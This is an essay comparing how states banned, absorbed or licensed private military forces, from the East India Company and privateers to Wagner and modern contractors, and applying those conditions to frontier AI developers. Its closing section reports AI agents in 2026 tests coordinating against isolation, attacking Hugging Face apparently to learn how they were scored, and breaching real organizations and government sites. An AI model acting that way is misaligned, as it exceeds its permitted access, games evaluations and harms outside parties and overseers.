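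Wood concluded that soldiers who spent their whole careers in one country, with interests separate from the rest of the army, could too easily organize against the state. According to Hansard, he argued that regiments that moved around the empire would be safer, because the army could send a discontented regiment elsewhere before the trouble spread. He therefore asked Parliament to merge the separate European force into the Queen's army.

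The Council of India opposed Wood. According to Hansard, critics in the Commons said that he was overriding the body Parliament had created to advise him, that London would be tempted to withdraw troops from India during a European war, and that the change would cost India about £200,000 a year. Wood thought that sum a small price for safety in a budget of at least £14 million. Parliament passed the bill in 1860, and over the next two years the Company's remaining European regiments became regiments of the British Army.

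The officers could not simply take their discharge. One experienced officer told Wood that everyone above the rank of major wanted to keep the separate army, while nine-tenths of those below preferred a merger. The younger men expected better careers in the larger service, but some former Company officers still had grievances in 1865.

The Crown could take over the Company's forts and guns by passing a law, but it still lost nearly half of the trained European soldiers. Any state that absorbed a company mainly for its staff's skills would face the same difficulty. An AI developer also depends more on skilled people than on property, although the state would keep the model weights if those people left, just as the Crown kept the forts.

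### The Royal Niger Company

Britain later absorbed another, much smaller company force in West Africa. George Goldie's trading company received a royal charter in 1886 to govern territory along the Niger River, and it raised an armed constabulary. The charter forbade a trade monopoly, but the company used duties and licenses to keep competitors out. In January 1895, fighters from Brass, a trading state that these rules had cut off from its markets, attacked the company's depot at Akassa. The Royal Navy destroyed Nembe, Brass's main town, in retaliation.

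French expansion finally led the British government to take over from the Royal Niger Company. France was sending troops into territory that the company claimed, and a few hundred private policemen could not hold a frontier against a European army. In 1897 the government began to raise its own West African Frontier Force under Frederick Lugard. It revoked the company's charter from January 1, 1900, paid the company £865,000, and granted it half of the royalties on minerals from part of the territory for 99 years. Most of the constabulary joined the new force. The company stopped governing but kept trading, and later became part of Unilever.

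Almost the reverse happened in India, where the Company lost its trade long before it lost its army. The Niger case also complicates the argument that rivalry makes states lenient with the companies they back. Rivalry with France led Britain to take over the Royal Niger Company after only fourteen years, because a private force had become too weak for the job.

### Wagner

While still at war, Russia tried to absorb the Wagner Group, a private military company run by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, and gave it three weeks' notice. Wagner fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries, although Russian law made no provision for private military companies. The state had paid for nearly all of its operations, and President Vladimir Putin later put the cost at about 86 billion rubles for the year to May 2023.

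On June 10, 2023, the Defense Ministry ordered all "volunteer formations" to sign contracts with it by July 1. Prigozhin refused. On June 24 his men occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column set off for Moscow and shot down several military aircraft on the way. Prigozhin turned the column back the same day under a deal brokered by Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus. The deal let the fighters sign with the ministry, go home or move to Belarus. Wagner handed over its tanks and other heavy weapons in July. Prigozhin and Wagner's military commander, Dmitry Utkin, died in a plane crash on August 23.

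The Russian state then broke up Wagner. Some fighters joined the regular army or the National Guard, and the Defense Ministry built a new force, Africa Corps, to take over most of the work in Africa. In June 2025 Wagner announced that it was leaving Mali, where Africa Corps took its place and employed many of the same men. At the end of 2025 Wagner still had fighters in the Central African Republic, where Moscow was pressing the government to accept Africa Corps instead.

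Prigozhin's mutiny and the White Mutiny both began when a state told soldiers that they now worked for it, but the British soldiers in the White Mutiny wanted money or passage home, and nobody led them against the government. Prigozhin commanded loyal troops in the field and stood to lose everything, whereas the Company's directors lived in London, had taken orders from the Board of Control for more than seventy years, and had shareholders with a guaranteed dividend. The gradual tightening of control over the Company is probably a large part of the reason it surrendered a quarter of a million soldiers without a fight.

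### What the state inherited

Britain still kept a very large army in India after 1858. The royal commission proposed a force of 270,000 men, 190,000 Indian and 80,000 European, compared with 280,000 before the rebellion. An MP pointed out in Hansard that this total left out the new military police, whom the commissioners thought hardly different from the regular Indian troops.

The government did not follow the commission's figures exactly, and by the early 1860s the army had shrunk to roughly 200,000 men. Its make-up changed even more, because the government raised the share of Europeans so that they could hold down the Indians if necessary. The government kept only about 8,000 of the old Bengal Army's roughly 120,000 sepoys and removed even most of those who had stayed loyal, according to *Composition of the British Army after the Mutiny*. These reforms protected the government against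 another mutiny but did little to protect Indians from the government.

Officials also disagreed about who would command the army. In August 1858 the commander-in-chief in London asked for all returns on the forces in India so that he could control those forces completely. The India minister refused, as a speaker recalls in Hansard. Both sides were part of the same government, and the Indians whose taxes paid for the army had no say in the dispute.

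The Queen's proclamation of 1858 promised Indians religious toleration and equal treatment under the law. Within a year, according to Hansard, the MP Henry Baillie complained that officials in India seemed inclined to defy the proclamation systematically. This is not very surprising, since most of them had held the same posts under the Company.

Famine also occurred under the Crown, though Marcuzzi and Terzi list it among the harms of Company rule that led to the takeover. More than five million people died in the famine of 1876–78 while India continued to export grain. In April 1919 Brigadier General Reginald Dyer ordered Indian Army troops to fire on an unarmed crowd at Amritsar, and they killed at least 379 people by the official count. An official inquiry condemned Dyer and he lost his command, but nobody prosecuted him, and the House of Lords voted in his favor.

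The later takeovers followed a similar course. By 1903 Lugard had used the West African Frontier Force to conquer the Sokoto Caliphate, in what is now northern Nigeria. The Royal Niger Company had never been strong enough to do that. In December 2025 refugees from Mali told the Associated Press that Africa Corps was killing and raping civilians much as Wagner had. Russia's government used to deny any connection with Wagner, but it cannot easily disown Africa Corps, which belongs to its Defense Ministry.

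## Licensing private military contractors since the 1990s

Russia broke up Wagner after the company turned on the state, but most governments that deal with private military contractors have left them in private hands and tried to regulate them. Britain set out possible rules in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Private Military Companies* (2002), a Green Paper, which invites comment before ministers decide on a policy.

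### Britain's six options

A scandal over Sandline International, a British company, had prompted the paper. Sandline had delivered arms to the forces of Sierra Leone's president in breach of a UN embargo (White 2016, *Regulation of the Private Military and Security Sector*). The report on the affair recommended that the government consider licensing such companies. The foreign secretary, Jack Straw, also expected demand for them to grow, because armies had shrunk after the Cold War and many weak states needed outside help. He hoped licensing would let governments encourage reputable companies and get rid of the others.

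The Foreign and Commonwealth Office also had privateers and company armies in mind. It saw little risk that they would return, but thought it safer to regulate contractors while there were still few of them. It listed six options:

- A full or partial ban on military activity abroad. This was the most direct option, but prosecutors would struggle to collect evidence in foreign wars, and Parliament would have to define "military activity". It would also cost British exporters business and deprive embattled governments of help.
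- A ban on recruiting people for military activity abroad, which would catch individual mercenaries more easily than companies.
- A license for each contract, on the model of the licenses that arms exporters already needed.
- Registration and notification. Companies would tell the government which contracts they were bidding for, so that ministers could object.
- A general license for the company as a whole, which the paper did not favor on its own.
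- Self-regulation, under which a trade association would write a code of conduct and expel members who broke it.

White thinks the paper leaned toward a strict form of contract licensing. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee also wanted licenses, some for companies and some for particular contracts. Britain had just begun to license security guards at home, where self-regulation had failed. But in July 2002 a defense minister told Parliament that companies selling military services abroad still needed no license (Hansard 2002), and the government then left the matter alone for seven years.

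When ministers returned to the issue in 2009, they consulted the public only on self-regulation. A submission in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Human Rights Annual Report 2008* called this an about-turn. In 2011 the next government appointed a trade body for the aerospace and defense industry as its partner in writing standards.

White gives three reasons for the change. Britain had come to rely on contractors in Afghanistan and Iraq, the companies had become much better at lobbying, and after the financial crisis the government wanted the cheapest option. Officials estimated that successful self-regulation would cover 90 percent of the industry. White replies that the other 10 percent would probably include the companies responsible for most of the abuse.

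### What an American export license covers

The United States already had the kind of license that Britain decided against. American law treats military advice and training as exports, like rifles. The legal definition, reproduced in the University of Washington's *Defense Service*, includes training regular or irregular foreign forces, even by correspondence course. American companies and citizens need approval before providing these services anywhere in the world, according to a summary of the rules by MSBDC, a small-business development center.

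The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls handles the applications. A company first registers with the directorate, then submits its proposed agreement with the foreign customer. For training, this is usually a "technical assistance agreement", one of three types that the department's *Guidelines for Preparing Agreements* (2022) cover. The directorate asks other offices in the State Department and the Pentagon whether the work would serve American foreign policy and security. It can approve the agreement, refuse it or add conditions, and it can later revoke its approval. In the 1990s the department had to notify Congress in advance only of contracts worth $50 million or more, which left out most training work.

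DDTC grants approval for the parties and purpose named in the agreement, relying on what the applicant has stated. Some work needs no agreement, such as giving a customer basic training on equipment it has lawfully bought from the United States.

The larger gap opens once the contractor is abroad. The political scientist Deborah Avant, who studied these licenses for her book *The Market for Force* (2005), found that embassies had a general duty to keep an eye on licensed contractors, but that nobody had the specific job of checking what they taught. A letter of marque was also a license for work far from home, but a privateer could not profit from it until a prize court had reviewed what he did. The American license has no such review. (Washington has since tried to extend export licensing to AI models.)

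The U.S. State Department can still punish a company that breaks the rules. In its *Investigation of Xe Services LLC*, the department charged the company, formerly called Blackwater, with providing military services without permission, breaking license conditions, making false statements and trying to sell to a country under an arms ban. The company agreed to a $42 million settlement in 2010 and stayed in business.

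### MPRI in Croatia

Croatia wanted American military help in 1994, when Serb forces held about a quarter of the country. A UN arms embargo covered all of the former Yugoslavia. According to *How ‘Operation Storm’ Destabilized the Balkans*, an article hostile to American policy there, the embargo also covered private military advice, and Pentagon officials responded to the request by referring Croatia's defense minister to Military Professional Resources Incorporated (MPRI). MPRI was a Virginia company run by retired American officers.

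MPRI signed the contract in November 1994, according to SourceWatch, and the State Department licensed the work. Officially, the company would teach Croatian officers how an army works in a democracy, including leadership, management and obedience to civilian ministers. In August 1995 the Croatian army launched Operation Storm, broke the Serb lines within days and retook most of the lost territory. About 200,000 Serbs fled or were driven out. Many observers doubted that such training could have improved the army so much.

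MPRI denied that it had taught tactics or helped to plan the attack. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US mercenaries accused of abetting genocide* reports that Serbs from the region later sued, alleging that the company had trained and equipped the Croatian army and designed the battle plan. The lawsuit does not prove the allegation, and neither does the timing of the offensive, since Croatia had been rebuilding its army for years.

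The State Department could have settled the question by sending someone to observe the classes. It had little reason to, because a stronger Croatia suited American policy and the license let Washington help without sending its own trainers. So the license gave the government control over whom MPRI worked for, but little reliable knowledge of what MPRI did for them.

Companies could also overturn a refusal through persistent lobbying. Avant recounts that MPRI applied in 1998 to advise Equatorial Guinea, a dictatorship with a very poor human rights record. The State Department's Africa bureau objected. MPRI lobbied officials and members of Congress, and the department approved the work in 2000.

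### Nisour Square

On September 16, 2007, Blackwater guards opened fire in Nisour Square, a busy traffic circle in Baghdad, killing 17 civilians and wounding 24, according to Rogin (2020), in *How the Blackwater pardons could have a lasting impact*. Some reports say the guards were escorting a diplomatic convoy at the time. But prosecutors said the team had left its base without permission after a car bomb about a mile away and ignored the embassy's orders to return, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Trump’s pardon of Blackwater four highlights deep divisions over Iraq war* (2020). The guards blocked the traffic, then fired on a white Kia that was approaching slowly, killing a medical student and his mother.

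Export licensing did not cover these guards because it applies to services for foreign customers, and they worked for the State Department. The department controlled them through a contract, which it could use to take away Blackwater's business but not to send anybody to prison.

Three legal systems might have done so. Iraqi courts were ruled out because the American-led occupation authority had given contractors immunity. Paul Dickinson, a lawyer for the victims' families, told Democracy Now! (2020) that this left only American courts. Military law was a doubtful basis for trying civilians. The remaining possibility was the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act of 2000, which lets federal courts try civilians who work with the armed forces abroad. Congress had extended it in 2004 to other agencies' contractors, but only if their work supported the Defense Department's mission. Blackwater's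 guards protected diplomats, so it was unclear whether the act covered them.

Prosecutors had seldom tested any of this. In JURIST's *Trump’s Blackwater Pardons Reveal Security Contractor Impunity Tendencies Typical for Republicans* (2020), a commentator who worked on the question in Washington in 2007 recalls a "suspiciously small number" of prosecutions and convictions.

The case took twelve years. A judge dismissed the first indictment in 2009 because prosecutors had used statements the guards had to give the State Department, their employer's client. An appeals court revived the indictment in 2011. In 2014 a jury convicted Nicholas Slatten of murder and three other guards of manslaughter. The appeals court ordered a new trial for Slatten and lighter sentences for the others. By the end of 2019 Slatten was serving life in prison for killing the medical student, and the others had sentences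 of 12 to 15 years, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump pardons of Blackwater contractors an ‘insult to justice’*.

The appeals court also held that the statute covered the guards. In the *Slough v. United States Petition for Certiorari* (2018), the defendants asked the Supreme Court to overturn that reading, which they called "virtually boundless", but the Court declined to hear the case. Senator Patrick Leahy repeatedly proposed a clearer law that would cover every agency's contractors, but Congress did not pass it.

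President Trump pardoned all four guards in December 2020. Haider Ahmed, who had survived four gunshot wounds and testified at the trial, wondered afterwards why he had bothered. The courts had eventually overcome the gap in jurisdiction, but the government that had hired the guards could still release them.

### The Montreux Document and the code of conduct

When the guards opened fire, governments were already working on an international response in talks that Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross had started in early 2006. The participating states adopted the Montreux Document in September 2008. It lists the existing legal duties of the state that hires a contractor, the state where the contractor works and the state where the contractor is based. It also recommends good practices, including licensing.

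The Montreux Document creates no new obligations. It has the support of 61 states and three international organizations, according to the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) page *The Montreux Document*. Of those states, 46 have a law specifically on private military contractors, according to the Swiss government interview *The Montreux Document is more relevant today*. That is a respectable number, but it does not show how many of the laws already existed or how many governments enforce them.

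Companies got their own code in 2010, the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers. White cites a minister's figure of about 500 signatories by late 2012, when no association yet existed to check on them. The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), which began checking in 2013, has attracted far fewer companies. Its *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists 177: 85 certified members, 22 working toward certification, and 70 affiliates, a status with lower requirements.

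The association had grown to 189 companies and ten member governments by April 2026, according to ICoCA's *Q1 2026 Board Meeting Minutes* (2026). Governments, companies and civil society groups each hold a third of the seats on its board. White objects that a truly independent body would give the industry no seats. The companies can delay decisions even by staying away. The April meeting could not adopt any resolutions because too few industry directors attended.

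ICoCA can investigate complaints, visit member companies and expel them. By July 2026 it had received 57 complaints, 19 of which alleged a breach of the code. Fourteen of those 19 arrived in 2026, so either people have only now begun to use the procedure or the association has changed how it sorts complaints. By July it had ended one company's membership that year.

Expulsion hurts a company only if its customers care. White points out that an expelled company can still trade, and that Blackwater survived its disgrace by renaming itself Xe in 2009 and Academi in 2011. But customers increasingly do care, and the association's staff told the board in April that growth came largely from buyers who require certification when they invite bids, especially in Iraq and Somalia. Swiss embassies write the requirement into their contracts, and every security company on the East African Crude Oil Pipeline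 must belong to the association. The staff were more worried about certified companies that subcontract the work to smaller ones.

Critics want binding rules. Orlando, an Italian politician who reported on the industry to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, calls frameworks like Montreux insufficient and cites Wagner's crimes in Ukraine. But any such rules would be hard to apply to Wagner, since its home state paid for its operations.

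States have been negotiating a UN instrument since 2017. At the April 2026 session, some worried that it would conflict with their own laws or burden lawful companies, according to *How can the international community hold private military and security companies accountable?* (2026) by DCAF, a Geneva center that works on the governance of armies and police. DCAF adds that lawsuits against contractors remain rare.

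### Two stricter laws

South Africa and Switzerland each ban some services and control the rest. Both were responding to a home-based company that sold armed force abroad. In South Africa this was Executive Outcomes, whose veterans of the apartheid-era army had fought for the governments of Angola and Sierra Leone. In Switzerland it was Aegis, a large British contractor that moved its holding company to Basel in 2010.

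South Africa's *Regulation of Foreign Military Assistance Act* (1998) forbids anyone to fight in an armed conflict for private gain, or to recruit, train or finance people who do. To provide any other military help, a company must first get authorization to offer its services, and then approval for the particular agreement. The defense minister decides on both, on the advice of the committee that controls arms exports, and can withdraw either at any time.

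The act defines military help broadly, to include advice, training, logistics, medical services and guarding people involved in a conflict, but not humanitarian work for civilians. The minister must refuse permission if the work would, among other things, violate human rights in the country concerned, worsen a regional conflict or harm South Africa's interests. He can also refuse it if the work would be "unacceptable for any other reason". South African courts can try citizens and companies for what they do abroad.

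Parliament later passed a stricter law, which President Thabo Mbeki signed in November 2007. ISS's *South African Mercenary Legislation Enacted* (2008) noted that two months later the law still lacked the regulations needed to apply it. Critics feared the law would rule out useful work. The researcher Michelle Small asks in UNHCR's *South Africa*, a news report on the law, whether the country was "shooting itself in the foot".

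Prosecutors still use the 1998 act. In November 2026 they charged a group of foreigners under it, most of them Zimbabweans, whom police had arrested on suspicion of traveling to fight for Russia (Africanews, *Five foreign nationals charged under South Africa's mercenary law appear in court*, 2026). One of them, Tafadzwa Sithole, pleaded guilty and received a suspended five-year sentence. *South Africa Convicts Zimbabwean Who Tried to Travel to Russia to Fight* (Magome, 2026) reports that he was an unemployed student who had applied online, and that a recruiter he identified as "Albina" had arranged his ticket. The act can be enforced against people at a South African airport, which is easier than policing what a company does in a foreign war.

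The Swiss law of 2013, in force since September 2015, relies mainly on notification. A company based in Switzerland must declare its security work abroad to the government in advance, and officials open a review if they see a reason to, according to an FDFA report on the law. The law's two absolute prohibitions bar companies from taking part directly in hostilities and from providing services that they can expect others to use for serious human rights violations.

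The Swiss government's *Federal Act of 27 September 2013 on Private Security Services provided Abroad* also forbids anyone to run or control from Switzerland a company that supplies fighters. This matters for a firm like Aegis, which could keep its guards in one country and its owners in another. The act also requires companies to sign the international code of conduct, making a voluntary code compulsory for them. BHR Law's *Federal Act on Private Security Services provided Abroad (PSSA)* lists the penalties, including up to three years in prison for breaking either prohibition. The authorities can also dissolve a company.

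| | South Africa, 1998 | Switzerland, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned outright | Fighting for private gain, and recruiting, training or financing those who do | Direct part in hostilities; services for serious human rights violations |
| Other services | Two permits, one to offer the service and one for the agreement | Advance declaration, with a review if officials want one |
| If officials do nothing | The company may not start | The company may normally go ahead |

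The Swiss notification system takes less of officials' time than a permit system would, which helps because the law covers so many activities. Mondaq's *The Swiss Federal Act On Private Security Services Provided Abroad PSSA* (2016) warned that many industrial companies might not realize the law applied to them, because it also covers logistical support for foreign armies and the maintenance of weapon systems. But notification depends on companies declaring their activities honestly and on officials noticing the dangerous ones, so a permit system is safer when a single mistake could do great harm.

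### When a state keeps control, and when it depends

Avant's book examines when states keep control of contractors and distinguishes three kinds of control over force. Functional control is about whether the force is effective, political control is about who decides on its use, and social control is about whether it respects values such as human rights and the rule of law. Hiring a company can improve one of these and damage another. Croatia, for instance, may have gained a better army, but the American decision to help it was made largely out of Congress's sight.

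In her account, states with capable institutions face the least risk because they can write good contracts, check the work and punish failures. Weak states often have the most to gain from a competent private force but are least able to manage one. Even in strong states, hiring contractors shifts power from the legislature toward the executive, which signs the contracts.

Avant also argues that a state has more control over companies that export military services when it is a major customer. American companies wanted Pentagon contracts, so they had good reason to avoid displeasing the US government even where nobody was checking. South Africa made stricter rules but bought little from the companies it regulated. Executive Outcomes closed at the end of 1998, and many South African veterans went to work for foreign companies, where their government had much less influence over them.

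But a state that buys a great deal from contractors may come to depend on them, and then it cannot credibly threaten to revoke their licenses. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, counted 3,061 Pentagon contracts with just 12 military companies from 1994 to the early 2000s, before the Iraq war made the industry much larger. The State Department renewed Blackwater's contract in Iraq about seven months after Nisour Square. Patrick Kennedy, a senior department official, told the New York Times in 2008 that without private security companies the United States would have to leave Iraq. White's account of Britain suggests that dependence can weaken regulation before any license exists, since reliance on contractors helped persuade ministers not to create one.

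A state may depend on an industry without depending on any one company in it. In January 2009 the Iraqi government refused Blackwater a license to operate. The State Department let the company's main Iraq contract run out that May and gave the work to a rival, Triple Canopy, so the guards kept working and the diplomats stayed. A company that can lose its largest customer has a strong reason to behave, and the growth of the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) suggests that buyers can use the same pressure to enforce a code that is not legally binding.

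This reply is mostly right, but the punishment was milder than it looks. Triple Canopy hired many of Blackwater's guards, and in 2010 Blackwater, by then called Xe, won new State Department work in Afghanistan. The threat to replace a contractor also depends on having a rival that can take over within months. Baghdad had one because guards and armored cars can move easily between companies. In 1858, Parliament wanted to get rid of the East India Company but still needed an army in India, and it had no such rival to turn to.

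## The conditions behind each choice, and which of them hold for frontier AI

Practical circumstances, such as whether a state could replace its private holders of force, probably explain its choice better than any general opinion about private force. The table compares seven of these circumstances from the government's perspective, using Britain for privateers and the East India Company, and Britain and the United States for military contractors.

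| Condition | Privateers, 1856 | East India Company's armies, 1858 | Military contractors, since the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the state have its own means of doing the work? | Yes, the Royal Navy | Only in part | Only in part, since armies had shrunk |
| Did it still need the private holder? | No | It needed the soldiers and officials, but not the directors | Yes |
| Did rivals gain more from the practice? | Yes, above all the United States | No | No |
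| Did foreign states hold the home state answerable for harm? | Yes | Foreign states pressed the question of who was sovereign, until 1814 | Seldom |
| Were the holders few, with assets a state could inherit? | No, many owners with ordinary ships | Yes, one company with an army, forts and revenues | No, many companies whose main asset was staff |
| Did a crisis force the choice? | No, though a war had just ended | Yes, the rebellion | No, though scandals prompted new rules |
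| Would others reciprocate visibly? | Yes | The question did not arise | Hardly |

The evidence for the privateering column is unusually good because the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, explained his reasons in a letter to Queen Victoria, which Thomson quotes. He wrote that Britain had the most overseas trade for privateers to attack and also "the largest Royal Navy which can do that which Privateers would perform". He remembered that French privateers had badly hurt British trade in the Napoleonic Wars even while the French navy was confined to port. More recently, when the Crimean War broke out, London had learned that Russia was asking for American permission to issue letters of marque to American citizens.

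Foreign governments had long put pressure on Britain over its privateers' behavior. After a British privateer attacked a Prussian subject's ship in the eighteenth century, Frederick the Great seized money he had borrowed from English lenders and used the interest to compensate the merchants. In 1780 and again in 1800, neutral states led by Russia agreed to defend their shipping by force if necessary.

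In India the difficulty was legal. The Company held Bombay under the authority of the English Crown, Madras by grant from Indian rulers and Bengal by conquest. Lord Cornwallis complained in 1786 that this muddle caused trouble in every negotiation with foreign nations. France and the Netherlands acknowledged British sovereignty in 1814. Thomson treats this diplomatic problem as the main reason the Company lost its power to govern. It explains why the Crown claimed the territory when it did, but the Crown took over the army 44 years later, and only the rebellion explains why it did so then.

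Governments have been held less responsible for what military contractors do. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Mercenaries, Private Security, and the Civilian Cost of Outsourced Coercion*, the unclear legal status of private force makes it hard to say who is responsible for it, and so easier for a state to use force and deny it. After Nisour Square, Iraq penalized Blackwater itself by refusing it a license.

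### Which conditions separate the routes

Britain could ban privateers because its navy could by then fight without them. A ban was impractical in India in 1858, where Britain still needed an army, and in Iraq, where the United States still needed guards.

Nationalization was more practical in India than in Iraq because of the number of companies involved and the kind of assets they held. In India, a single company, the East India Company, had regiments, forts, tax revenues and a staff of officials, and the Crown could take over all of it with one act of Parliament. A government that nationalized Blackwater would have acquired armored cars and the employment contracts of guards who could move to a competitor the next month.

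Two conditions seem to matter mainly for bans: whether rivals gain more from the practice, and whether they will visibly give it up too. A ban helps a state much less if others ignore it. Cheating on the Declaration of Paris would have been easy to notice, because a privateer carried a government commission and had to bring his prizes into port. According to Thomson, 42 of the 46 states invited to join had done so by March 1858. The British could not have been sure of this beforehand. *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'* describes the declaration as the first multilateral treaty to make new international law, so they had no earlier example to judge by.

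The remaining conditions do less to explain why governments chose different routes. In all three cases, private force caused its home government some trouble abroad, and a war, a rebellion or a scandal came shortly before each decision. This suggests that foreign complaints and sudden shocks prompted governments to act, while the other conditions explain which route they chose.

The list leaves out the fear that a private holder might become stronger than the state. Thomson was struck by how little governments worried about this, even when the East India Company ruled most of India. Wagner's march on Moscow is an exception, but by then the Russian state had already begun to absorb the company. This fear is prominent in recent writing about AI companies, but the three main cases provide very little evidence of how a frightened state behaves.

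### The awkward cases

The United States is the easiest of the awkward cases to explain. It refused the ban while its navy was small and offered to join in 1861, when it was the stronger power at sea, much as we would expect from the conditions. Crawford adds that Congress was not especially attached to its constitutional power to commission privateers. The government kept to Marcy's demand for immunity for private property at sea until the attack on Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941.

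Yet the United States has kept to the ban in its wars since 1856, according to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *The Case Against Letters of Marque*. The seven conditions explain why it refused to sign better than they explain why it has complied. Its compliance is probably due mostly to closed foreign ports and, later, a large American navy.

The Hudson's Bay Company fits less well. It governed about a twelfth of the earth's land surface, and no one successfully challenged its charter for two hundred years. It had no large army for Britain to inherit, and no mutiny forced Britain to act. Thomson attributes the end of the company's rule to outside causes. The United States came out of its Civil War with a large army, and in 1866 Irish nationalists raided Canada from American soil. Neither the company nor the Province of Canada could defend the territory, and Britain did not want to pay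 to defend it.

Under an agreement of 1869, the Hudson's Bay Company gave up its territorial rights for £300,000 and one acre in every twenty opened for settlement. Britain guaranteed the loan with which Canada bought the land. The company had wanted for decades to stop paying to govern its Red River colony, and it kept its trading posts and carried on as an ordinary business. So a state can absorb a company's governing role without taking over its trade, and it can pass what it absorbs to another government. Pressure from a rival also led to absorption here, as it later did on the Niger, which counts against treating rivalry as a condition for bans alone.

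The Dutch state had little choice about the Dutch East India Company. The company was bankrupt by the 1790s, and the revolutionary government took over its territories and debts. Reform had been difficult because the directors and the politicians were largely the same people. According to a complaint in a 1622 pamphlet, shareholders who appealed to the magistrates, the admiralty or the States-General (the Dutch parliament) found company directors sitting in each of them.

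The American ban of 1794, which forbade citizens to fight in foreign wars, fits the table least well. The United States was then a weak state on the edge of world politics, and by Thomson's account Britain more or less forced the ban on it because Americans were fighting for France. Nearly every other state later passed similar laws. Foreign pressure both made the American government act and led it to choose a ban, even though it had few of the advantages Britain had in 1856.

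The same American law banned filibusters, private adventurers who led armed expeditions against neighboring countries, but for decades it worked badly. Juries refused to convict filibusters, and local officials helped them. In 1812 the government publicly disavowed an agent who had seized Spanish territory in Florida, but it kept supporting his men for about two years. Another filibuster, William Walker, governed Nicaragua for eighteen months. The expeditions stopped after 1860, partly because the Civil War left the federal government much stronger.

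A state's ability to enforce a ban at home is therefore also one of the conditions. Its ability to monitor what it pays for may be another. Tabarrok argues in *The Rise, Fall, and Rise Again of Privateers* that privateers fell out of use after the federal government made their performance hard to monitor.

### What so small a sample can show

Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, but the table has only three columns. Several conditions changed together from one case to the next, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The cases also aren't independent. Britain made two of the choices within about two years, and nineteenth-century laws against mercenaries shaped the contracting industry of the 1990s. The cases are also a poor sample, because each was chosen as a clear example of its route.

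Thomson saw the same problem in her own larger study. She wrote that a truly comparative method was impossible because the forms of private violence were not wholly independent cases. She also concluded that a different set of circumstances ended each practice, and that governments never set out to abolish private violence in general.

A few cases can still refute a general claim. The American law of 1794 refutes the idea that only states with a strong force of their own ban private ones. Documents such as Palmerston's letter are better evidence than the pattern in the table, because they record what a decision-maker thought he was doing. Mabee finds that military contractors resemble privateers more than they resemble past mercenaries, because they are professionals who work for profit and provide services similar to those of regular forces. If he is right, states banned one activity and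 licensed a fairly similar one, so the nature of the activity alone cannot explain their choices.

The conditions are therefore useful as questions to ask about a new case, but they cannot predict which route a government will take, let alone show which one it should take.

### The conditions in the frontier AI industry

The US government has no frontier model of its own. It buys access from companies, and its need for them is growing. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) cites June 2026 reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic had also placed engineers inside the agency. The NSA is part of the department that had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk a few months earlier, so the government continued to rely on the company despite a bitter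 dispute.

Building a public substitute would be very expensive. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Not all of this is for AI, but it shows roughly how much spending a government would be competing with.

The companies need the government too, for chips, electricity, permits and access to foreign markets. But the government has less power over them as a buyer than it has over military contractors. A War on the Rocks review of *The Modern Mercenary* describes the United States as by far the world's largest customer for private security companies. Frontier developers also sell to businesses and consumers around the world, so a threat to stop buying puts less pressure on them.

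The US government has several suppliers of frontier AI, but in space it relies mostly on one company. Marcuzzi and Terzi calculate that SpaceX accounted for 94 percent of the mass that American rockets put into orbit in 2025. When President Trump threatened SpaceX's contracts that year, Elon Musk threatened to retire the capsule that carries American astronauts to the International Space Station. No single AI developer could make an equally strong threat as long as its competitors are about as good.

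Only five American companies and a handful of Chinese ones develop frontier AI. Taking them over would be harder than taking over the East India Company, because others own so many of the assets they rely on. The Cairo Review points out that the laboratories depend on cloud contracts, chip purchases and energy deals, and that a takeover would raise questions of compensation, intellectual property and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly. A state that acquired Anthropic would still have to deal with the cloud companies whose data centers run its models.

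Rivalry works differently than it did in 1856, because the United States leads in AI and would give up more than China if both stopped. China also depends on private companies for its best models. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing would hesitate to seize one of these companies, because the company's researchers might leave and its work might slow down.

Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, are somewhat behind the best closed ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, compiles an index of general ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led it in late September 2026 with 58 points. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its own open-weight model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro. A gap in points can't be converted neatly into months of delay, but this one is small enough to matter for policy. The Cairo Review argues that whenever Washington restricts an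 American model, open Chinese models become more attractive to foreign users who want access that no government can withdraw.

It is also hard to tell whether others are holding back. A privateer had to appear in a port before he could sell anything, whereas a company can train a model in a data center without announcing it. Government secrecy makes this worse. The Cairo Review criticizes American plans to keep model evaluations classified, arguing that any pause in development would have to include China.

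No crisis has yet forced the government to choose a route, but a small one in June 2026 showed how unprepared it was. Officials came to believe that users could bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, Anthropic's public version of Mythos, and got access temporarily restricted. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly raised the alarm, and Anthropic responded that the problem was limited. According to The Cairo Review, the companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials seem to have improvised the procedure, and it remained unclear who had the authority to hold back a model.

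### AI agents that entered outside systems

More serious incidents followed in the summer. In July, AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

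At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during tests that went back to April. Staff had set up the tests wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model's malicious software package ran on 15 outside systems. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. The systems that companies' agents entered that year also included an Australian government portal.

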